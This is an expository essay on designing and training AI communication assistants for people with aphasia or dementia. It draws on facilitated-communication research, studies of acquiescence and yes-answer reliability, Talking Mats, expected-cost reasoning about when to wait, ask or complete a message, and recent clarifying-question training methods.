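Baker's *Facilitated Communication* describes results that seemed astonishing: children who couldn't read or speak suddenly wrote poetry and solved complex mathematical problems. In the early 1990s, thousands of people attended workshops and bought equipment. About 8% of the children also typed that someone had sexually abused them, but only when a helper was assisting.

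It was reasonable to believe that people who couldn't speak might have a great deal to say. Rob's doctors assumed otherwise and ignored his pain for three days. But watching someone type with a helper couldn't show who was choosing the letters, especially when the helper already knew the answer.

Researchers settled the question with hidden-target tests, in which the disabled person receives information the helper doesn't have. The table illustrates these tests with invented objects.

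| Person sees | Helper sees | Typed answer | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | "Key" | Could be either |
| Key | Nothing | "Key" | The person |
| Key | Cup | "Key" | The person |
| Key | Cup | "Cup" | The helper |

In 1993, Wheeler and colleagues played different questions through headphones to the helper and the disabled person. The typed answers matched the questions the helper had heard.

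Many other tests followed, and critics of the method have collected them in *Controlled Studies*. In a 1995 study of 22 disabled people and their school helpers, only 2 of 192 responses could have come from the disabled person. In another study that year, two of eight people seemed to pass on some messages, but the researchers couldn't rule out other explanations. A 2014 Finnish study tested 11 pairs in familiar surroundings. When the helpers didn't know the answer or couldn't see the keyboard, the pairs produced only three correct or partly correct answers in total.

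In one case from *Controlled Studies*, a father had to leave home and couldn't contact his son for six months because of typed accusations. Researchers then found that the boy answered correctly only when the helper knew the answer, and concluded that he lacked the communication skills to have made the accusations.

The method could also hide a person's real ability to communicate. In a 1996 study, a person with moderate developmental delays couldn't pass on any information through a helper's typing, but gave only correct responses when exchanging picture cards with a teacher who didn't know the answer. The person also preferred the cards.

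### How people lose track of their own answers

The helpers seem to have been sincere. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow's *Clever Hands* (2003) tries to explain how someone could type a message without realising it. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer questions by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's unconscious movements. The trainer never accepted that he was the source of the answers.

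The researchers first asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions completely at random. Random answers should be right half the time, but the students got 82% of easy questions right, such as whether a triangle has three sides, and 54% of questions that were too hard for most of them. People apparently find it hard not to use what they know. A $50 prize did not help a later group answer more randomly, although those who could win it overestimated how well they had done.

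The next experiments added a partner. Each participant rested two fingers on the "yes" and "no" keys, and the partner placed two fingers on top. The participant had to sense tiny movements in the partner's fingers and press the key that the partner wanted. Participants then estimated how much of the influence on the answers had come from the partner. The correct figure was zero, because the partner was working with the researchers and heard only the question numbers, not the questions.

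| Situation | Easy questions right | Influence credited to partner |
|---|---|---|
| First test with a partner | 87% | 36% |
| After a film supporting the method | 82% across both film groups | 41% |
| After a film debunking it | 82% across both film groups | 24% |
| Last test, fingers touching | 92% | 43% |
| Last test, no touching | 94% | 32% |

In the first of these tests, all 19 participants credited the partner with some influence, and six thought the partner had contributed more than they themselves had. Belief in the method increased the credit people gave the partner but had no effect on how many answers they got right. Even people who had just watched a film explaining that the method doesn't work gave the partner about a quarter of the credit.

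The participants were students answering simple questions, so the experiments can't prove what happened in every classroom. They do show that a sincere, fairly ordinary person can supply an answer and believe that someone else helped produce it. The debunking film only reduced this mistake, and the warnings in the *Science Advances* study had no measurable effect, so telling users that an assistant might influence them is unlikely to be enough.

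Helpers in the studies by Wegner and colleagues attributed their own words to another person. An AAC user might make the opposite mistake and take a model's words for their own, but the studies didn't test that. The results apply more directly to a carer who chooses among an assistant's suggestions on someone else's behalf. For example, a son who expects his father to stay at home might select "Sorry, I can't make it" and believe that his father had glanced at it.

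### What being able to refuse changes

A suggestion on a screen differs from facilitated communication because the user can refuse it independently. A facilitator who guided someone's hand could also produce the "no", and even an objection to the method would have come through the facilitator. Weinberg refused 130 suggestions at the airport without anyone else touching the phone, and the model could not press the button for him.

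That protection depends on how the assistant works. If it accepts its own suggestion after five seconds of silence, users who need longer to respond can't refuse it. If users must delete an unwanted sentence letter by letter, refusing is possible but laborious. The old problem can also return when a carer operates the screen, although the carer can reduce it by asking the user to point to a choice and not guiding their hand.

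Being free to refuse suggestions lets users keep words they dislike out of their messages, but it protects them much less from suggestions that change what they want to say. In the *Science Advances* study, suggestions had this effect even on people who accepted none of them. Mor Naaman, one of the study's researchers, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea is his.

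An assistant could follow the same order by waiting for a clue from the user before it shows any suggestions. The father might manage the word "car" or choose a picture of a steering wheel. From either clue, the assistant could tell that his message is about getting there before its suggestions could lead him toward a refusal.

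## How far a yes can be trusted, and how to choose a response

Suppose the father manages to say "car", and the assistant asks, "You don't have a lift on Sunday?" He presses "yes". The guess may be right, but he may also have misread the question, tend to agree with most questions, or just want them to stop. Before the assistant texts his daughter, it needs some idea of how reliable his answer is.

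### What a yes is worth

Let *p* be the chance that the guess was right before he answered, and *f* the share of wrong guesses that he accepts. To keep things simple, assume he accepts every right guess. If *p* is 0.6, then 60 of every 100 guesses are right, and he accepts them all. If *f* is 0.3, he also accepts 12 of the 40 wrong ones. He has now said yes 72 times, and the guess was right 60 of those times, or 83%. In general:

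*P(right given yes) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)f)*

If he accepted only 5% of wrong guesses, the chance that an accepted guess is right would rise from 83% to 97%. The table shows this chance for other invented values.

| Wrong guesses accepted (*f*) | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 30% | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| 100% | 30% | 60% | 90% |

A user who accepts every guess gives the assistant no information, so the last row repeats *p*. The first column's *p* is close to the one-in-three success rate for guessing a missing word in the harder Cinderella test. If a user accepted 30% of wrong guesses at that rate, about four in ten of the accepted words would be wrong.

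People also reject right guesses, as Rob did with butter. This mostly wastes time, but it makes a yes slightly less informative too. If the father accepted only 80% of right guesses and 30% of wrong ones, the 83% would fall to 80%.

### Wrong words that people with aphasia accept

The best available stand-in for *f* comes from a test of single words. In *Using word-picture verification to inform language impairment locus in chronic post-stroke aphasia*, Durfee and Harnish (2022) showed 60 pictures to 16 people with aphasia. Each picture appeared with its own name, with a word related in meaning (a couch with "chair"), with a similar-sounding word (a candle with "candy") and with an unrelated word (a broom with "fox"). Participants pressed a button to say whether the word matched. They took the test twice, once hearing the words and once reading them.

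These rates follow from the scores that Durfee and Harnish print for each person.

| Wrong word | Accepted when heard | Accepted when read |
|---|---|---|
| Related in meaning | 12% | 15% |
| Similar in sound | 6% | 7% |

Individual rates varied widely around the averages, from 2% to 63% for words related in meaning. The man with the highest rate, aged 70, accepted 38 of the 60 wrong words when he read them but only 19 when he heard them, so reading the guess aloud would help him a great deal. A man of 73 did better when reading, accepting three wrong words compared with nine when he heard them. With *p* at 0.6, a yes from someone who accepts 12% of wrong guesses is right 93% of the time, while a yes from someone who accepts 63% is right only 70% of the time.

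Words related in meaning are the most relevant here because a language model's wrong guesses usually fit the topic. A better model will make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be more plausible and harder to spot. If so, *f* could rise as *p* rises, and users who have learned to trust the assistant would need to check its guesses more carefully.

Participants matching a word to a picture could see the picture on the screen, whereas a user checking an assistant's sentence has to hold the intended message in mind while reading the assistant's version of it. Sentences are also harder to understand than single words. But participants had to answer as quickly as they could, which may have caused some errors, and people may be better at recognising what they meant than at judging drawings. The rate for an assistant could therefore be higher or lower than 12%.

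Researchers often screen people with aphasia for reliable yes-or-no answers before a study. In *Self-Perception of Physical Function Contributes to Participation in Cognitively- and Physically-Demanding Activities*, candidates heard a three-sentence story twice and qualified if they answered at least three of four questions correctly. Someone guessing at random would pass 31% of the time. This screen was reasonable for the study because the researchers followed up doubtful cases in person, but passing it would be a weak basis for letting software send messages whenever the person answers yes.

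A longer check would be better, but even then it is hard to show that *f* is low. Ten questions with a pass mark of nine would let through about 1% of random guessers. But a user who correctly rejected ten wrong statements in a row could still have an *f* as high as 26%, by the usual 95% confidence standard. Ruling out an *f* above 10% would take 29 correct rejections in a row. Few people would want to sit through such a long check, which would feel much like the test questions that Fang and Mao had to answer at home. An assistant could offer a short version during set-up and treat the result as a rough guide.

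### Agreeing by default in dementia

Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content *acquiescence*. Earlier studies cited in *Can you tell people's cognitive ability level from their response patterns* found more of it among people with lower cognitive ability, who were also more likely to give conflicting answers to similar questions. In slides on collecting questionnaire data from people with dementia, Gridley (2023) describes participants who misunderstood questions, seemed unsure how to reply, or gave the answers they apparently thought the interviewer wanted. A question such as "Do you mean you don't have a lift?" also hints at the expected answer.

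Memory loss may add another reason to say yes. In *Conceptual fluency at test shifts recognition response bias in Alzheimer's disease*, Gold, Marchant and colleagues (2007) showed abstract coloured shapes to 48 people with Alzheimer's disease and 48 healthy older adults. Five minutes later, participants saw a mixture of old and new shapes and said which ones they had seen before. For half of the participants, a label such as "TRUCK" appeared just before each shape in this test, which made the shape look like a recognisable object.

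The labels made people with Alzheimer's much more likely to say they had already seen a shape that was new. For shapes unlike any in the first part, their false "yes" answers rose from 29% without labels to 48% with them. The healthy group's rate was 12% either way. Gold and colleagues think the label made each shape easier to take in, and that this ease felt like familiarity. Healthy people can check that feeling against an actual memory of the shape, but people with Alzheimer's often can't.

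A fluent sentence is also easy to read. Someone who has forgotten what they were saying might read "Sorry, I can't make it" and feel that it was what they meant. The experiment supports this only by analogy, because nobody in it was judging their own message, but it suggests that polishing a guess could make it harder to reject.

Not everyone with dementia leans towards yes. In *Verbal Encoding Deficits Impact Recognition Memory in Atypical "Non-Amnestic" Alzheimer's Disease*, people whose illness mainly affected memory said yes too readily, while those with other forms showed no clear tendency either way, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance. It may also be possible to change the tendency, since Deason, Tat and colleagues (2017), in *Response Bias and Response Monitoring*, cite earlier work in which instructions made people with Alzheimer's more cautious about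 saying they recognised something. An assistant could say "This is only a guess, and it may be wrong" before each question, but nobody has tested whether that would help.

Some people will not answer. In the 22 studies that Gridley reviewed, response rates often fell below 50% when participants had moderate to severe dementia, or when researchers collected data in care homes or hospitals. An assistant that treats silence as agreement would send many messages that users had not accepted.

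### Do tired people accept more?

Frisch and colleagues say that tired users will accept bigger predictions, but nobody seems to have measured this. If they do, they may be deciding that a close guess is good enough, which is sensible, or they may have stopped checking properly. Frisch and colleagues recommend recording when users accept a close-enough prediction and when they feel they have to edit it, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

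There is some indirect evidence that users check guesses carelessly. One participant in *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* said that after several failed attempts to communicate, he would give up or agree with the other person even when it wasn't what he meant. This is another reason to limit the number of guesses. By the third attempt, the assistant has already offered its best guesses and the user has lost patience. If the chance that a guess is right (*p*) has fallen to 0.3 and the chance that the user accepts a wrong one (*f*) has risen to 0.5, an accepted guess is right only 46% of the time.

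Careless agreement could also mislead an assistant that learns from its user. Suppose 60% of its guesses are right all day, and the user accepts all of those, but also accepts 5% of wrong guesses in the morning and 50% in the evening. The share of guesses accepted rises from 62% to 80%. If the assistant treats each acceptance as a success, its guesses will appear to improve every evening, and it may start making longer ones when the user is rejecting fewer mistakes.

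### Talking Mats

One way to reduce the problem is to avoid yes-or-no questions. Talking Mats, a communication tool developed at the University of Stirling, uses picture symbols and a visual scale. To find out what help someone wants at home, a care worker might hand them a picture of cooking, which they place under the part of the scale that matches their view. This makes it harder to agree with everything, because there is no statement to agree with. The pictures also stay in view, so the person doesn't have to remember the question.

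In *Talking Mats*, Murphy, Gray and Cox (2007) interviewed 31 people at three stages of dementia about their well-being. Each person had an ordinary conversation, a structured conversation and one using the mats. According to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Using 'Talking Mats' to help people with dementia to communicate*, the mats improved communication at every stage, reduced repetition and kept people engaged.

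*Methods and approaches to facilitate inclusion of the views, perspectives and preferences*, a systematic review, lists the detailed results by stage of dementia, and they are a little less uniform. People with moderate dementia understood more, were more engaged and stayed on topic better with the mats than in either kind of conversation. People with late-stage dementia also stayed on topic better, but were not significantly more engaged than in ordinary conversation. The mats took longer than ordinary conversation at both stages.

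In a later study by Oliver, Murphy and Cox (2010), people with dementia and their family carers both felt more involved in discussions when they used the mats. The first randomised trial, *Talking Mats and self-perceived involvement for service recipients with dementia* (Bångsbo, Dunér and Olsson, 2026), assigned 101 people receiving home care in Sweden to conversations with or without the mats. But the groups didn't differ significantly in how involved or satisfied they felt.

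The trial may have missed a real effect. Both groups rated their involvement close to the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement. The same staff led both kinds of conversation, so their training with the mats may have improved the ordinary conversations too. About a quarter to a third of participants didn't complete the questionnaires. The printed average involvement scores after the first conversation, 3.82 with the mats and 3.62 without, are also further apart than the statistical test beside them implies.

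A more basic problem is that a researcher read the questions aloud and participants said how involved they had felt. People who tend to agree, or who want to please, would give high ratings in both groups. Bångsbo and colleagues also report that people with more severe dementia felt more involved, and suggest that the mats may help this group. That result would also fit with people agreeing more readily as their dementia progresses. Even if participants did feel involved, that doesn't show that the care worker got the right answer about cooking.

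### Checking a message with pictures

Pictures can also help people check what an assistant has understood. *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* involved 11 people with aphasia, eight of whom tried a tool that used an image generator to illustrate what they said or typed. The user then said whether the picture matched. If they said yes, the tool passed on the original words, and if they said no, it offered three alternatives, each with its own picture.

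One woman said "Sunday" and got pictures of ice cream sundaes. She said that without the pictures she wouldn't have realised such a misunderstanding could happen. She called the extra checking steps "tiring, but necessary."

The pictures were often wrong for reasons unrelated to the user. When a man entered "soup", the tool drew a book labelled "noun", and a woman who wanted to go out for brunch got a picnic in a meadow. These errors came from DALL-E 3, an old image generator, and current ones would make fewer. Better pictures wouldn't have helped the man who spent five minutes trying to check a word he couldn't find. He had said "sheet", knew it was wrong, and then rejected "seat", "blanket" and "pillow".

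A no can also be unclear. A woman who wanted a vegetarian sandwich rejected a picture of an ordinary one, and the tool then offered a sandwich, a wrap and a burger. The category was already right, so the tool should have offered different sandwiches. It could have asked, "Wrong thing, or wrong kind?"

Some meanings are hard to draw. "I don't have a lift" might produce a picture of a car, which would fit "I have a lift" just as well. Another participant had once said Monday when she meant Wednesday, and was afraid of making similar mistakes. A calendar with the day marked would show that error much better than a generated scene. Pictures seem most useful for objects and places, which is why ordering food worked as a demonstration.

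The study can't show how much the pictures reduced *f*, because nobody counted how many errors users caught and how many they missed. The researchers also operated the tool for the participants over video calls. Several people doubted they could use it in a group, where, as one put it, others would "just go on to the next thing".

### Safer ways to ask

The assistant can offer two short options and "Neither". For the father, the two options might be "No lift" and "Not feeling well". If he answers "yes", he hasn't chosen one, so the assistant can tell he is agreeing by default. He might still press the left-hand button out of habit, but when the message matters, the assistant could swap the positions and ask again.

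"Neither" is essential because all the suggestions can be wrong. A man in the probes study typed "I went to Balti", meaning Baltimore, and the tool offered Lahore, Gilgit and Karachi, which are all in Pakistan. Someone who has to pick one of the three can only give up or choose a wrong answer. The options should also be brief. The same study's sentence builder was meant to produce sentences of no more than ten words, and some participants still found them too complex.

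The assistant can also check a yes by asking the opposite question. After the father says yes to "You want to come on Sunday?", the assistant asks, "You want to stay at home on Sunday?" If he says yes to both, it shouldn't send anything. "You want to stay at home?" is probably better than "You don't want to come?", because negatives make questions harder to understand and a yes to a negative question is ambiguous.

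Questionnaire designers have long used reversed questions to prevent careless or automatic agreement, but the results have been disappointing. In *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013) analysed the answers of 700 people with bowel disease to 20 questions about fatigue, half of them reversed. Reversing the questions didn't prevent such agreement and seemed to add confusion. For example, 4.4% gave clearly contradictory answers about whether they could do a little or a lot physically.

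van Sonderen and colleagues object that a contradiction doesn't reveal whether someone was agreeing automatically, not paying attention or confused. That is a serious problem for a researcher who needs a score. An assistant has an easier job, since any of the three is a reason not to send the message yet.

The reversed question also blocks some correct messages. Suppose the father accepts 30% of wrong guesses and answers the reversed question incorrectly 20% of the time, and that these errors are independent. Of 100 guesses, 60 are right, and 48 of those pass both questions. Of the 40 wrong ones, 12 pass the first question and about two pass both. Messages that pass both questions are right 95% of the time, up from 83% with the first question alone, but the reversed question has blocked 12 correct messages. The gain would be smaller if he had misunderstood a word that appears in both questions.

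Before sending, the assistant should also show the whole message and the recipient's name, much as a partner sums up in Supported Conversation. It could read the message aloud as well. The two men's very different results with heard and written words suggest that users should be able to choose either form or both.

Finally, the assistant can hold a message briefly so that the user can undo it. The delay has to suit the person. One man in Durfee and Harnish's study took an average of 6.2 seconds to accept or reject a written word related to the picture, so a five-second countdown on a full sentence would usually run out before he had judged it. Undo also depends on the user noticing the mistake. Someone who accepted the wrong message because he misread it may well misread it again, and once a device has spoken the message aloud, he can't undo it.

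### Choosing by expected cost

All these checks take effort, so the assistant has to decide when a guess is worth offering. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed a general method in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read an email and estimated whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked, or went ahead, depending on which had the highest expected value. When the program was unsure, asking was often best.

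The version here applies the same idea to an unfinished sentence and adds the chance that the user accepts a wrong guess. It needs three costs:

- *W* is the cost of waiting, including the user's time and effort and the chance that the message never gets finished.
- *c* is the cost of reading and answering a guess.
- *L* is the harm done by a wrong message.

Waiting costs *W*. Silent completion does harm only when the guess is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. Offering a guess always costs *c*. If the guess is right, that is all. If it is wrong and the user rejects it, the user is back to waiting, and if the user accepts it, the wrong message goes out:

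*cost of offering = c + (1 − p)[(1 − f)W + fL]*

Suppose *W* is 20, *c* is 4, *p* is 0.6, *L* is 60 and the user never accepts a wrong guess. The expected loss is 20 for waiting, 0.4 × 60 = 24 for silent completion, and 4 + 0.4 × 20 = 12 for offering, so the assistant should offer. These numbers and the others in the table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The table keeps *p* at 0.6 and *c* at 4.

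| Situation | *W* | *L* | *f* | Wait | Offer | Complete silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch message, reliable yes | 20 | 60 | 0 | 20 | **12** | 24 |
| Lunch message, unreliable yes | 20 | 60 | 0.3 | 20 | **17** | 24 |
| Lunch message, very tired user | 80 | 60 | 0.3 | 80 | 34 | **24** |
| Serious message, reliable yes | 20 | 2,000 | 0 | 20 | **12** | 800 |
| Serious message, unreliable yes | 20 | 2,000 | 0.3 | **20** | 250 | 800 |

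An unreliable yes makes little difference to the lunch message. For a serious message, such as agreeing to an operation, it raises the expected loss of offering from 12 to about 250, and waiting then has by far the lowest expected loss.

The formula also gives the largest *f* at which offering still beats waiting:

*f < (pW − c) ÷ [(1 − p)(L − W)]*

The limit is 50% for the lunch message and about 1% for the serious one. Even the most accurate people in Durfee and Harnish's study accepted nearly 2% of the wrong words that were related in meaning. If those rates carried over to sentences, a single yes from anyone in the study would not be enough for the serious message.

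If adding the reversed question brings another loss of 4 and works as well as it did in the earlier example, the loss from offering a serious message falls from about 250 to about 65, which is still more than the loss from waiting. For the lunch message, the loss rises from 17 to 18, so the question isn't worth asking.

An open question such as "What about Sunday?" may be the better choice when a yes is unreliable. Suppose asking carries a penalty of 6, getting no answer adds 20, and the father can answer half the time. The expected penalty is 6 + 0.5 × 20, or 16, whatever the stakes, provided that his answer is correct and the assistant understands it. For the serious message, that is lower than the penalty for either waiting or offering a completion, because the content comes from him. Asking would be a poor choice for someone who can't find the word, since the penalty would then be 26.

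### How fatigue, stakes and requests change the answer

Fatigue raises *W*, which makes every kind of help more attractive. In the table, the very tired user does best with silent completion, because waiting has become worse than sending a wrong message about lunch. Many people would find that result troubling, and it depends on the lunch message being easy to correct. If *L* were 200, the expected loss would be 80 for silent completion and about 50 for offering, so the assistant should ask even an exhausted user. Fatigue may also raise *f* and *c*, since a tired person finds reading harder, and both make offering less attractive.

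Higher stakes usually favour waiting, but sometimes silence is dangerous, as it was for Rob when his catheter was hurting him. If a patient stops after "the pain is...", *W* might be 500 rather than 20. With *L* at 2,000 and *f* at 0.3, the expected harm is 500 from waiting and 384 from offering a guess, so a guess is worth offering even though the patient's yes would be unreliable.

A user can also tell the assistant in advance to help whenever he gets stuck. When a pause has just begun, he may find the word himself, so *W* might be only 5. With a reliable yes, offering a suggestion is worthwhile only if *c*, the burden of dealing with it, is less than *pW*, which here is 3. An unexpected suggestion with a *c* of 4 does more harm than good. If he has asked for suggestions and expects them, *c* may be only 2, and the assistant should offer one at once.

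When he asks for help finding a word, he isn't giving the assistant permission to send whatever it finds. A wrong message would do just as much harm and be just as hard for him to spot.

Acting without asking is most justified for very small completions. If the assistant is 98% sure that "Sun" means "Sunday" in the lunch message, completing it silently has an expected loss of 1.2, compared with 4.4 for offering the completion when the user's yes is reliable. When *L* is 2,000, the expected loss of silent completion rises to 40, and the assistant should ask. For example, it should ask about the day of a scan appointment even when the day seems obvious.

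### When the assistant is too sure of itself

The calculation needs a trustworthy value for *p*. A model is *well calibrated* if the guesses it rates as 90% likely are right 90% of the time. Many models aren't, and poor calibration can lead the assistant to choose the worst response. For the lunch message with a reliable yes, silent completion has the lowest expected loss once *p* passes 0.9. If the model puts *p* at 0.95 when it is really 0.6, the assistant will complete silently based on a calculated expected loss of 3, when the true figure is 24, the highest of the three responses.

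Correcting the model's confidence requires a record of what users meant, but ordinary logs contain only what they accepted. If 60% of guesses are right, and users accept all of those plus 30% of the wrong ones, the success rate calculated from the logs will be 72%.

The assistant may have even less information about *L*. It can't tell that this lunch is for his granddaughter's birthday, or that he and his daughter have just made up after a quarrel. Designers could set *L* high for categories such as health, money, legal matters and consent, and let the user add others. That would catch some serious messages, but not the one about the birthday lunch.

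### Whether authorship has a price

A deeper objection is that some things shouldn't go into the calculation at all. Griffiths and colleagues argue that users must consciously choose or help to build their messages. Someone who agrees with them won't accept that the tired man's right to speak for himself is worth 60 points, or that his exhaustion can outweigh it.

Making *L* enormous doesn't solve this, because even a tiny chance that the user accepts a wrong guess would then make offering worse than waiting, and the assistant would stop offering help to almost everybody. People who care about authorship usually want users to have suggestions they can refuse. They object to the assistant speaking without permission.

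A better approach is to rule out unacceptable actions first and then compare the penalties of the rest. If the assistant may not silently complete whole messages, its options with the tired man are waiting, with a penalty of 80, and offering a completion, with a penalty of 34, so it should offer. He could relax the rule himself when he is rested and can understand what he is agreeing to. He might let the assistant finish single words, or send "Running late" without asking, and still insist on seeing every reply to his daughter.

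## Training an assistant to wait, ask or offer

To follow the expected-cost rule, an assistant must sometimes leave a sentence unfinished, and ordinary training does little to teach a language model to do that. The model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. Given "Sunday... I don't...", it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software picks one and repeats the step. The model learns where texts end, but it doesn't learn to leave the next word to someone else. The personalised model in *I, Robot?* had the same limitation because it was trained only to continue its user's sentences.

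Companies then adjust the model using people's preferences. Raters usually see a conversation and compare possible next replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this makes models presumptuous, because raters may prefer a complete answer over a question whose benefit comes later. A rater comparing "I don't think I can make it on Sunday" with "You don't... what?" would see a finished message and a question that helps only after the father has replied.

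### Judging a reply by what happens next

Zhang and colleagues changed what the ratings measure. They used factual questions that people had interpreted in different ways, and created a simulated user for each expected answer. The training then had four steps:

1. The model writes six possible clarifying questions.
2. Each simulated user replies to each question.
3. A model answers each user, taking the reply into account.
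4. The program ranks the questions by the share of users who got the answer they expected.

For a version that could also answer immediately, the ranking included a direct answer. If the direct answer tied with a question, the direct answer ranked higher, which discouraged needless questions.

The rankings supply pairs of better and worse replies for a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises this quantity:

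*loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w) ÷ π₀(w)) − log(π(l) ÷ π₀(l))])*

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities the model now assigns to the winning and losing replies, and π₀ gives those probabilities before this training. β controls the strength of the adjustment, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start the bracket is 0, so the loss is 0.69. With β at 1, if the winning reply becomes twice as likely as before and the losing one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22.

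The table shows how well the final answers matched the expected ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the model learned from | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Sample clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Samples, then ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Samples, then results of the next turn | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ratings of single replies had mixed effects, while looking one exchange ahead helped every model. But the simulated users knew the answers to their own questions, unlike real people asking factual questions. The researchers discarded replies that gave the answer away, but subtler hints could have remained, which might explain why asking also helped with questions that had only one answer. The simulation fits the father's case better, because he knows what he wants to say.

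The models learned what to ask better than when to ask. The Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask a question did so 56% of the time. Its choices agreed with human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead. A simulated user had a goal, such as producing a particular article, and the program played out possible conversations after each candidate reply. It scored each conversation with a formula that has three parts:

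*score = task success − min(λ × words read and written, 1) + engagement*

The formula measures length in tokens, and λ sets how much weight length gets. Another language model judged engagement. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between better replies and the amount of computation.

In simulations, the best version of the trained assistant solved 16.5% of a set of hard maths problems, compared with 11.0% for the original Llama model and 12.5% for the original model when instructed to ask questions. In a study of 201 people writing documents, users were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained assistant than with the original and spent 10.4% less time.

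Two parts of this score would need to change for people who struggle to speak. It penalizes words read and words written equally, but someone who uses switch scanning takes about 35 seconds to write a word. It also rewards engagement, and an exhausted user may want as little engagement as possible.

### Teaching the choice between asking and answering

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a model to decide whether to ask a question or give an answer. They started with conversations in which the right choice was already labelled. For each one, a larger model wrote a losing reply that did the opposite. If the right step was to ask which year a customer meant, the losing reply guessed the year and answered.

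The model being trained then wrote its own reply. If it had chosen the wrong kind of step, its reply became the losing one. Otherwise, a simulated user continued the conversation until the model gave an answer, and the whole exchange became the winning one if that answer was correct or the losing one if it was wrong. The model therefore learned both to ask questions and to use the user's replies.

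They tested the method on questions about financial tables. The scores below give equal weight to recognising when to ask and when to answer.

| Training method | 50 conversations | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the correct replies | 69.0 | 82.3 | 86.9 |
| DPO, without ask-or-answer pairs | 59.4 | 61.3 | 87.7 |
| Ask-or-answer pairs and simulation | 82.2 | 86.0 | 89.6 |

The advantage was largest with only 50 conversations, which is encouraging because this problem has so little data. But the method depends on correct labels, and Chen and colleagues call this its biggest limitation. For example, nobody can label "I do it" correctly without knowing whether the speaker left out "not".

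The researchers made clear database requests ambiguous by altering them systematically. After 250 examples, even the model that learned only by copying correct replies chose the right step 99.8% of the time, probably because it had learned to spot the alterations. An assistant trained on sentences that a program had cut short might likewise learn to spot the cuts, then fail when a real person trailed off.

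### Recovering details the user left out

All three studies used models that are now old, but newer research builds on their methods. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) studied the problem closest to the father's in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant could question a simulated user who had the full description but volunteered nothing. The assistant's reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the final description.

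For each request, the program ran 32 conversations and compared each one's reward with the average. Suppose four conversations recover 20%, 40%, 40% and 100% of the details. The average is 50%, so training makes the choices in the last conversation more likely and those in the other three less likely.

| Behaviour with a patient simulated user | Details recovered before training | After training |
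|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| Asks one question per hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

The trained model was no better at guessing, so nearly all the improvement came from its questions. The model needed only 290 training examples. In a study with 76 people, it also helped users match a target picture more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. But these users could look at the picture while they answered, whereas someone with aphasia may have nothing to look at when they can't find a word.

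Another problem is that the reward counts the hidden details the assistant recovers but doesn't penalize details it invents. An assistant trained this way could write "I don't have a lift on Sunday, so I'll stay at home" and receive full marks for the lift, even though it made up the part about staying at home. A reward for the father's assistant has to penalize invented endings like this one.

In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an assistant doesn't receive part of a user's reply. They trained models to handle shop requests and travel bookings with simulated users, then replaced some of the users' sentences with "inaudible". This resembles a bad transcript more than a user failing to find a word, because the user believes they were clear.

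Training on damaged replies barely helped. With about 40% of sentences missing, a model trained on damaged replies finished 74.8% of booking tasks, compared with 74.6% for one trained on complete replies. Telling the model that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a lost sentence, but changed its success rate by less than two percentage points. Asking once at the right moment recovered far more than asking every time something was missing.

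The model succeeded more often when it kept a hidden note of what the task required, what was missing and what it had already tried. The training program compared choices from different conversations when the notes described the same situation, and the success rate rose to 81.5%. For the father, the note might record that his message is about Sunday, that the missing part is something he doesn't have, and that he has already rejected "time".

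### Training voice models to stay quiet

Waiting is a different skill in speech, because a voice model has to decide many times a second whether to make a sound. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for training this timing directly. For each stretch of conversation, the model produces several continuations and is rewarded for the better ones. The aim is to teach the model when to begin, pause or stop an answer, separately from what to say.

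*AdaptDuplex* (Zhou, Shang and colleagues, 2026) represents each decision about whether to speak as a separate token in the model's output. An operator can then make the "speak" token less likely while the model is running, without retraining it.

Suppose the model gives "speak" a probability of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing the odds by ten lowers the probability to about 13%. The same adjustment lowers a probability of 98% only to 83%. In principle, this makes the assistant much less likely to speak during doubtful pauses while still letting it answer fairly promptly when the user has clearly finished, which a longer silence timer can't do. The benefit depends on the original probabilities. If the model gives a 98% probability that the father has finished at "I don't", the assistant would still interrupt him.

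### A proposed training set

None of these methods was designed for people with aphasia, dementia or severe fatigue. The following proposal combines parts of them, and nobody has tested it.

Each example would begin with a hidden message that the simulated user wants to send, such as "I don't have a lift on Sunday." The designers would write the message, so they wouldn't need annotators to guess it. They would also list its essential parts and some statements it doesn't include, such as "I'm not coming."

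The simulated user would then try to say it. The length of the pauses, the kinds of errors and the abandoned attempts would come from recordings of people with aphasia, not from rules for deleting words. Some users would find the word after ten seconds, others only after a guess, and some never. The set would also need:

- short but complete messages, such as "Sunday... no lift", so that the model doesn't learn to treat every fragment as unfinished
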